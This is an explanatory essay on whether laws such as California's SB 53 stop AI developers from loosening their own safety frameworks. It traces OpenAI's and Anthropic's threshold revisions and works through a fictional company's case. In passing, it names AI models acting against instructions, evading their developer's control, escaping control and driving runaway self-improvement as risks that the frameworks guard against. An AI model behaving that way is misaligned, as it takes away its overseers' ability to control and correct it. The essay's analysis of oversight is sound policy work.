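# Writing voluntary AI safety frameworks into law: does it stop developers from loosening them?

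## What are voluntary AI safety frameworks, and what does it mean to write them into law?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models describes which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. These are abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, decided how strict to make them, and kept the right to rewrite them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lawmakers then used the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

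A voluntary policy is a framework that a company publishes by choice, and a statutory framework is one that it publishes or files to satisfy a law. One document can serve as both, but several companies now keep two that differ in important ways.

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, had agreed to publish their own frameworks. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless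 reduced, and to explain how they chose them. In the extreme case, they committed not to develop or deploy a model. They also left themselves room to change their approaches, which "may evolve", but agreed to publish any changes and the reasons for them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework and four more had joined the Seoul commitments. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that signed the commitments but published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. The commitments contain no penalty for failing to publish. The twelve published frameworks also vary considerably. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve include some provision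 for revising the framework.

### The parts of a framework

A working framework has a capability threshold, a test, a set of safeguards and a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not patched. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the general goal.

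That description is the capability threshold. It is fairly concrete for a safety framework, but it leaves a lot undefined. OpenAI doesn't say how many counts as "many" or what "hardened" means.

Nobody can directly measure an ability described in those terms, so the test relies on stand-ins. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses and has the best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. After a high score, the group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study by human experts or outside evaluators. OpenAI calls this decision a "holistic judgment" on all the available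 evidence. The group then sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which can reject them. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decision.

The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on the model's capability level. For a model with High cyber ability, it requires security controls. It also requires protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model acting against instructions before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's response to missing safeguards also depends on the level. At High, it does not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

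Under that last rule, the company that must halt also writes the standard that ends the halt, and OpenAI had not written a Critical standard when it published this version in April 2025. It said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. The text is therefore most likely to change just when it starts to bind, though such a revision can tighten the rules as easily as loosen them, and OpenAI presented this one as an extension.

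Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals go ahead without equivalent ones. To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

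### Five routes to a looser framework

A developer relaxes its framework when any change in wording, interpretation or conduct lets it proceed with less protection than the framework earlier required. For example, suppose that a fictional company, Larkfield AI, has published a promise about models that can break into a hospital network without human help. It will not release such a model until outside testers have spent thirty days trying, and failing, to get past its safeguards.

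The most visible way to relax a framework is to edit its text. Larkfield changes "thirty days" to "five days" and posts the new version. Developers edit their frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* already shows a ninth. But the number of versions is weak evidence of relaxation, because many edits add protections or only tidy the text. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. To tell whether an edit relaxes a framework, one has to compare what the developer must do before and after it.

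A developer can also reinterpret a framework without changing its wording. Larkfield, for example, decides that "outside testers" includes contractors who work in its own offices. Loosely worded thresholds make this easy, even when nobody is acting in bad faith. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic settled on the overall rate and called the edit a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. That may be true, but a model would probably double researchers' productivity well before it doubled the overall rate of progress, so the choice of reading determines when the threshold is met. Competitor clauses also allow a developer's obligations to shrink without any change in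 wording, once the developer judges that a rival has moved first.

Classifying a model below the threshold avoids both problems, since the developer can leave its promise as written. Larkfield's model gets into four of five test networks, and the company concludes that the model has not yet shown the ability. Because the tests only approximate the real ability and the company has to judge the results, outsiders have great difficulty telling an honest borderline call from a convenient one. In February 2026 Anthropic said of one of its AI research thresholds that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than the company would like. Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's own argument that its earlier policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards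 or even a pause.

A developer can also simply break its own rule, as when Larkfield releases the model on day twelve. The cases that developers have admitted are small. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months, with Anthropic arguing that rushed tests are worse. That reason is sensible, but the case also shows how quickly a company can go from missing a rule to changing it.

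The last route is to move a promise into a non-binding document. Larkfield deletes the thirty-day rule from the framework it files with the state and repeats it in a blog post about its goals. A company can do something similar without any law, by recasting a commitment as an aspiration, but the route becomes much more useful once a law gives force to one document and not another. OpenAI's statutory framework for California and the EU is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI says it will keep a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's statutory framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, but the explicit instruction to halt development appears only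 in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

### Four kinds of legal duty

Codification means giving a safety framework legal effect. Lawmakers have done this by attaching duties to frameworks that the companies still write, not by copying the companies' thresholds into statute. A law can impose any combination of four such duties.

A duty to publish requires the developer to have a framework and make it public. A duty to follow its own framework makes a departure from it a breach of law. California's SB 53 imposes both duties. In the passage that METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish its framework. A duty to justify changes lets the developer revise its framework if it publishes its reasons, which is roughly what the companies at Seoul had voluntarily promised. Under a legal minimum, a law or a regulator sets a level of safety, and the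 developer may not go below it whatever its own framework permits.

The duties to publish, to follow and to justify all start from the developer's own text. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the company choose where to put them. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet the AI Act, requires somewhat more. Its signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but they still decide where the tiers lie. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. This helps to explain why industry resistance was mild, and it means that when the law took effect, it required little that these companies had not already offered.

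The table sets the duties against the routes. It shows what each duty could do in principle, if someone enforced it competently.

| Route | Publish | Follow own text | Justify changes | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the text | Exposes the edit | No | Raises the cost of the edit | Blocks edits that go below the minimum |
| Reinterpreting it | No | Blocks it if a regulator or court reads the text for itself | Only if a new reading counts as a change | Blocks it if the minimum is precise |
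| Classifying a model below the threshold | No | Only if the text fixes the test | No | Only if an outsider runs or checks the test |
| Not complying | Helps outsiders notice | Blocks it | No | Blocks conduct below the minimum |
| Moving a promise to a non-binding document | Exposes it if the promise was in the legal text | No, once the promise has left the legal text | Raises the cost if the promise was in the legal text | Blocks it if the minimum covers the promise |

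Requiring a company to follow its own safety framework strongly discourages it from breaking its commitments but doesn't stop it from removing them, which may change how companies behave. Under a purely voluntary policy, a company faces some embarrassment whether it breaks a promise or deletes it. Once the company can be fined for breaking a promise but only has to publish a reason for deleting one, deletion becomes the safer choice. A company writing its first framework under the law can more simply promise less or make vaguer promises.

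One objection to this argument from incentives is that companies also want to avoid embarrassment. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old commitment to pause increased the risk to its reputation from releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A duty to justify changes could have the same effect, because it would give critics, customers and legislators a dated statement of what the company gave up and why. How much this deters a company depends on whether anyone with influence over it reads the statement and objects.

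Loosening is hardest to prevent when it happens through classification, the decision about whether a model is dangerous. A legal minimum does nothing about a dangerous model if the developer alone makes that decision, so the value of every threshold depends partly on who runs the test and who can question the result. If a regulator sets the minimum low, companies that had gone further may lower their standards to match it.

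The central question is how these duties affect a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. They might make the threshold binding, so that a company that has promised to halt does halt, and can't avoid it by rewriting the promise once a model reaches the threshold. They might still let the company rewrite the promise, but only on the public record. Or they might lock in a weak version of the threshold, because the company's lawyers put into the legal text only what the company is certain it can meet, and nothing in the law gives anyone a reason to raise it later. The answer may differ between legal routes, and a law could end quiet breaches without making the promises any harder to edit.

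## How and why have developers loosened their own thresholds?

The best-documented cases of loosening are at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies made most of these changes openly, by editing the text of their frameworks and publishing their reasons. Several of the edits came shortly before a promise would have started to burden the company.

### Why promises become more expensive

Suppose that Larkfield AI, the fictional company from the previous section, promises in 2023 to pause if one of its models learns to break into hospital networks. Its managers estimate a one in ten chance of that happening within three years and think a pause would cost $5 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $500 million, and in return Larkfield gains a good reputation and can hire people who care about safety. Then a model learns to break into hospital networks. The pause would now cost the full $5 billion,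 and Larkfield has already had most of the benefit of promising it. If a rival with a similar model doesn't pause, the pause would cost Larkfield even more, because customers would leave.

Economists call this a commitment problem. Larkfield's managers may have been sincere in 2023 and still have good reason to back out later, and anyone who foresees this should discount the promise from the start. The usual remedy is to have someone else enforce the promise, but voluntary policies have no outside enforcer. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

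### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, scored each model's risk from low to critical with its safeguards in place. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Under the April 2025 version, which has no such score, OpenAI may release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI explained that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability.

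This is less of a relaxation than it looks. The old rule also let OpenAI release a very capable model if safeguards lowered its score. The score was a poor test, because a model that refuses a plain request for help with a weapon will score low even if a determined user could easily persuade it to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, calls the old approach to misuse deeply confused and the new one sounder, but objects that "sufficiently minimize" is vague enough to fit any level of danger. The new framework is better reasoned but lacks a clear threshold, which makes it harder for outsiders to show that OpenAI has violated it.

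OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe. Persuasion did not meet the five criteria OpenAI had adopted for the risks it tracks, which include its high bar for severe harm. The reason is coherent, but OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed the category. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported the complaint that the change made a mandatory test voluntary. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

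In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In another, less noticed change, OpenAI promised in 2025 to have outside testing only where it decides that a release warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI had ignored the first promise and calls the second "weaker but more honest". The revision also tightened some rules. The old framework had one sentence on models that act against instructions, and the new one requires safeguards against such behavior before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability.

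OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists the competitor clause, described in the previous section, among the changes. OpenAI argues that when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the risk to everyone rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. That makes sense for misuse, because guarding OpenAI's model achieves less if anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model. It makes much less sense for a model that escapes its developer's control, since a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first. The clause nevertheless covers every category OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement.

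### Anthropic's changes in 2025

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It combines security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with filters that block dangerous conversations.

In version 2.1 of its policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping states' weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said the promise added needless complexity because thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels.

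Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, made a narrower change. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that a would-be bioweapon maker is more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month.

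Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security required, and that stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's published argument about insiders is reasonable, but its changelog cites no new evidence for it, and the most obvious change by May was that the company had to meet the standard.

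### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document. The table compares the main provisions of the old version, as described by Williams and Freund, with those of the new one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | A promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all rivals at the same level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | If it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |
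| Security for more capable models | Protection against theft by state-level attackers, as a company requirement | The same protection as a recommendation for the whole industry; Anthropic itself keeps ASL-3 and funds ambitious security research | One company may be unable to meet the highest standards without collective action |
| AI research | Two thresholds: automating an entry-level remote researcher, and dramatically accelerating AI progress | One threshold: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | None specific to this change, though it found preset thresholds in general more ambiguous than expected |
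| Safeguards for future models | Escalating ASLs with required controls | A strong argument that risk is low, with no fixed list of controls | Fixed lists are "overly rigid" |

The security change has the weakest support. To show how hard its old requirements were to meet, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation is roughly SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky makes a better case. He expected that protecting model weights from state-backed hackers within about two years would mean halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

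Anthropic dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research and kept the higher one. Under the old policy, if a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It no longer has to do so. Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category. Anthropic did not explain these removals.

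The new policy also adds requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and must say whether the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments.

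Karnofsky argues that such goals can work better than a threat to stop. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because many departments had to cooperate on a public target that proved achievable. But the requirements for the next level felt so remote that staff lost their urgency. He says he can't be confident the Roadmap will have the same effect without the threat of delay.

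#### The competitor clause becomes the rule

Anthropic has had some version of a competitor clause since 2023. Williams and Freund recount that the clause at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy made loosening much easier, allowing it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

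Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to go further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted, if it could do so at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model while doing so.

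The reversal matters most when developers don't know what their rivals are doing, which is most of the time. Karnofsky says it is very hard to learn how good competitors' safeguards are, and often even what their models can do. Under the old clause, Anthropic's promise stayed in force if it lacked evidence about rivals. Now Anthropic needs "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about them before any promise to delay applies, so without it the company is free to continue.

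### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, powerful models would still arrive, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

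I think the argument is strongest against an automatic pause, because a company that pauses whenever its own threshold is met, whatever its rivals are doing, may well do so when pausing would achieve nothing. The argument is weaker as a reason for going ahead, because it depends on the company being more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all act on that belief, they all continue. Anthropic also says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

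A pause might still do some good by alarming governments. METR's original proposal relied on a similar effect, since a developer that continued because of its rivals was supposed to tell its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that anyone would respond. He describes a "grey zone", possibly a long one, in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position over biological weapons for more than nine months, despite running a large laboratory trial. He thinks that pausing in the grey zone would look like a false alarm.

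Karnofsky and Anthropic describe the problem differently. Anthropic calls it a collective-action problem, one that companies could solve if each trusted the others to hold back. Karnofsky says today's race does not fit that model, because some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the promises that depend on rivals' good behaviour will rarely apply, and he says himself that they mostly signal intentions.

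The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change in the wake of a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, then in a dispute with the company. Karnofsky's account makes the campaign an unlikely main cause, because he had been pushing for the revision since February 2025. He says the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws, including the pressure not to declare thresholds crossed, and was not prompted by a new danger or a sudden loss of hope in regulation. But he also reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. As the commitment problem predicts, a design flaw of this kind becomes urgent when the company expects to have to keep its promise.

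### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July 2026, loosening it in some ways and tightening it in others. In April, it reworded the AI research threshold and added that it might consider pausing even where none of its promises about competitors applied. This restored the option to pause but did not require it. Later that month, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

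In May, version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the February wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The wording in version 3.4 (2026) covers weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it has in mind. Whether the change is a relaxation depends on which model the threshold is applied to.

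In July, version 3.4 redefined the AI research threshold again. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold also applies if the rate of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. The new rate must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, which is probably a higher bar than the 2018–2024 average used in February. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows about eighty-one-fold.

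Anthropic also ruled out a case that some readers would have counted. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met, because Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and sees no acceleration here. That choice is defensible, but each time Anthropic redefines the threshold, it also changes when it might have to delay, because the promises to delay in version 3.0 apply only to models past the threshold.

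The same version guaranteed access to an unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also added a requirement to disclose, in general terms, when it removes material from the public version of the report.

### Broken promises or honest limits?

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. The main evidence is how employees described the old policy. Evan Hubinger, an employee, had told a sceptic online that under it "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Hubinger has since replied that he meant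 only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so on a strict reading it broke no commitment. But Karnofsky accepts that people could readily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A company that gains trust from such an impression owes something to the people who believed it, even if it reserved the right to change its policy.

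Williams and Freund, of GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also point out that version 3.0 left every existing safeguard in place, and that the Risk Reports give outsiders more structured information than any other developer provides.

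The point about existing safeguards is correct, but it matters less than it seems to, because thresholds exist to govern models that the company has not yet built, and Anthropic weakened its promises about those models. Anthropic had also narrowed the existing security standard nine months earlier by excluding insiders.

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Thezvi thanks the company for saying so in advance. Their complaint is that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision, since otherwise nobody has reason to believe its next promise. Williams and Freund share part of this worry. They fear other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.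 Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Engadget, liked the reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### Which revisions could a legal duty have affected?

OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's 2025 changes came before any of the laws applied. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and later versions came after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties. We can still ask what each kind of duty would have done if it had covered the voluntary policies from the start.

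A legal duty to justify changes would have altered little, because OpenAI and Anthropic already published reasons for most of their changes. It would have mattered where they gave none, as when Anthropic removed nuclear, radiological and cyber material. Because the duty would not have required good reasons, OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion and Anthropic's explanation for excluding insiders would probably both have met it.

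A legal duty for developers to follow their published frameworks would have helped most with OpenAI's promise to use independent auditors. If the company ignored that promise, as its critic says, a regulator could have demanded that it hire auditors or face a penalty. But the duty might instead have led OpenAI to delete the promise sooner, and Anthropic to delete its commitment to pause.

Only a legal minimum could have blocked the edits themselves, and only on the points it covered. A rule that developers must protect their model weights, for instance, would have stopped Anthropic from excluding insiders from the threats it guards against only if the rule named insiders. A minimum that bound every developer would also weaken Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0, that rivals could carry on without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic makes a similar point in the policy, writing that its industry-wide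 recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

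## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require when a framework changes?

In all three states, a developer may change its safety framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois copied this rule almost word for word from California. Only California's rule is binding now, since its law took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework duty in Illinois begins a year later.

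### Who SB 53 covers and what a framework must address

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its framework duties to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train such models must publish basic facts about each new one and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework.

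Legally, a framework is a set of documented procedures for managing "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

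That definition puts some limit on what a developer can drop. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but it could not have removed them so easily from a statutory framework, because the definition lists them. The definition also sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths. However, OpenAI could still have stopped tracking persuasion without legal difficulty, because the definition doesn't include it. The cyber part of the definition also excludes a model that makes skilled hackers much faster, as long as the hackers supervise the attack.

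The framework must cover ten topics. It must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies after the assessment, how it reviews the assessment and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents, and handles internal governance and the risks from its own use of its models. The remaining topics are how the developer takes account of outside standards and how it revisits and updates the framework.

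These provisions don't set a level for any threshold, though one could try to infer one from the text. The thresholds must serve to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the definition of catastrophic risk includes numbers. If a model could kill hundreds of people without reaching a developer's lowest threshold, the developer has arguably not written the framework that the law requires.

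It's a decent argument, but it probably fails because the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" the defining of thresholds, and an honest description of a lax approach would meet that requirement. The California Legislature also wrote in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency", and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. An attorney general who sued over the level of a threshold would have a weak case.

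### The rules on changes

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After the review, it can leave the framework unchanged or lower the standard. Whenever it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It must comply with its framework at all times, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't.

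A developer does not have to warn anyone before a change takes effect, and no official has to approve it. The developer can change a threshold that one of its models has already reached. It does not have to keep the old version online or mark what it changed, so outsiders who want to compare the two may need their own saved copy. The law also sets no standard for a good justification for a change.

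The California Legislature also did not define "material modification". If a developer raises a threshold so that a finished model now falls below it, the change is material in any ordinary sense of the word. It is harder to judge an edit that the developer describes as a clarification, and harder still to judge a change to something the framework never mentioned. Fewer changes count as modifications when a framework contains less detail. Suppose that Larkfield AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, says in its framework only that it tests its models on "realistic hospital networks". It can replace those networks with better-defended ones, which its models are less likely to break into, without changing a word of the framework.

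Some other provisions do constrain a developer that wants to loosen its framework. One requires it to describe how it updates the document. Since the developer must also comply with the framework, any promise it makes there about changes becomes enforceable. If Larkfield writes that its board must approve every new threshold, or that it will give 60 days' notice, skipping either would break the law. But the law doesn't require such promises, and a cautious lawyer would advise against making them.

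Developers are also barred from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they comply with their frameworks. This includes the reasons they give for changing a framework. A company that raises a threshold to meet a launch date can stay within the law by saying so, but may break it by attributing the change to new research. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

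The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. A developer that uses a model only internally does not have to publish this report. It sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

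SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government body. A developer that agreed to remove a safeguard for a federal customer could therefore argue that it no longer had to follow its framework for that contract.

### A threshold raised a week before release

Larkfield is now a large frontier developer, and its promise about hospital networks is in its statutory framework. Under that framework, a model counts as dangerous if it breaks into at least three of five test networks without human help, and a dangerous model must pass thirty days of outside testing before release. Larkfield's new model breaks into four. Its release is a week away, and the outside testing has not begun. On day 0, Larkfield's managers adopt a new version of the framework, in which a model counts as dangerous only if it breaks into all five networks.

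| Day | What Larkfield does | Is it lawful in California? | What Larkfield must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Finds that the model breaks into four networks | Yes, but releasing the model now would break the framework | Nothing new; the old framework is online |
| 0 | Adopts the higher threshold | Yes, if it follows any procedure for changes in its own framework | Nothing yet; the 30 days start |
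| 1–6 | Prepares the release and tells nobody about the change | Yes | Nothing yet |
| 7 | Releases the model without the outside testing | Yes if the new version already governs, no if it has no force until Larkfield publishes it | A transparency report on the model |
| 8–29 | Sells access to the model | Depends on the same question as day 7 | Nothing more |
| 30 | Publishes the new framework | Yes | The modified framework and a justification |
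| 31 onwards | Has still published nothing | No, Larkfield has missed the deadline | Both documents, now late |

If the new version governs the release, customers can use the model for 23 days before Larkfield has to explain why it changed the rule. If Larkfield misses that deadline, it risks a penalty, but SB 53 does not cancel the change or require Larkfield to withdraw the model.

#### Which version governs the release?

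The text doesn't settle this. Larkfield's best argument is the 30-day rule. A developer has 30 days to publish a modification after making it, so the modification must exist, and presumably apply, before publication. If an unpublished change had no force, the deadline would matter little, because any developer that wanted to rely on a change would publish it at once.

The Attorney General could reply that the framework a developer must follow is the same one it must publish. The developer must write, implement, comply with and publish "a frontier AI framework", and an unpublished version on a company server does not fit that description. Otherwise, a company that had broken its framework could excuse the breach by producing an amendment dated the day before. The California Legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its main purpose is transparency.

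Larkfield's reading fits the law's wording slightly better, but the Attorney General's fits its purpose better. Until a court decides, a careful company will publish its new framework before it releases the model.

It has another reason to do so. In the transparency report on day 7, Larkfield must summarise the cyber assessment and its result. Suppose it writes that the model "did not reach our cyber threshold" while its website still shows the old threshold of three networks. The statement is accurate under the new version, but anyone checking it will use the old one. Larkfield would have trouble defending the statement as reasonable. To be safe, it has to disclose the new threshold in the report or publish the new framework the same day.

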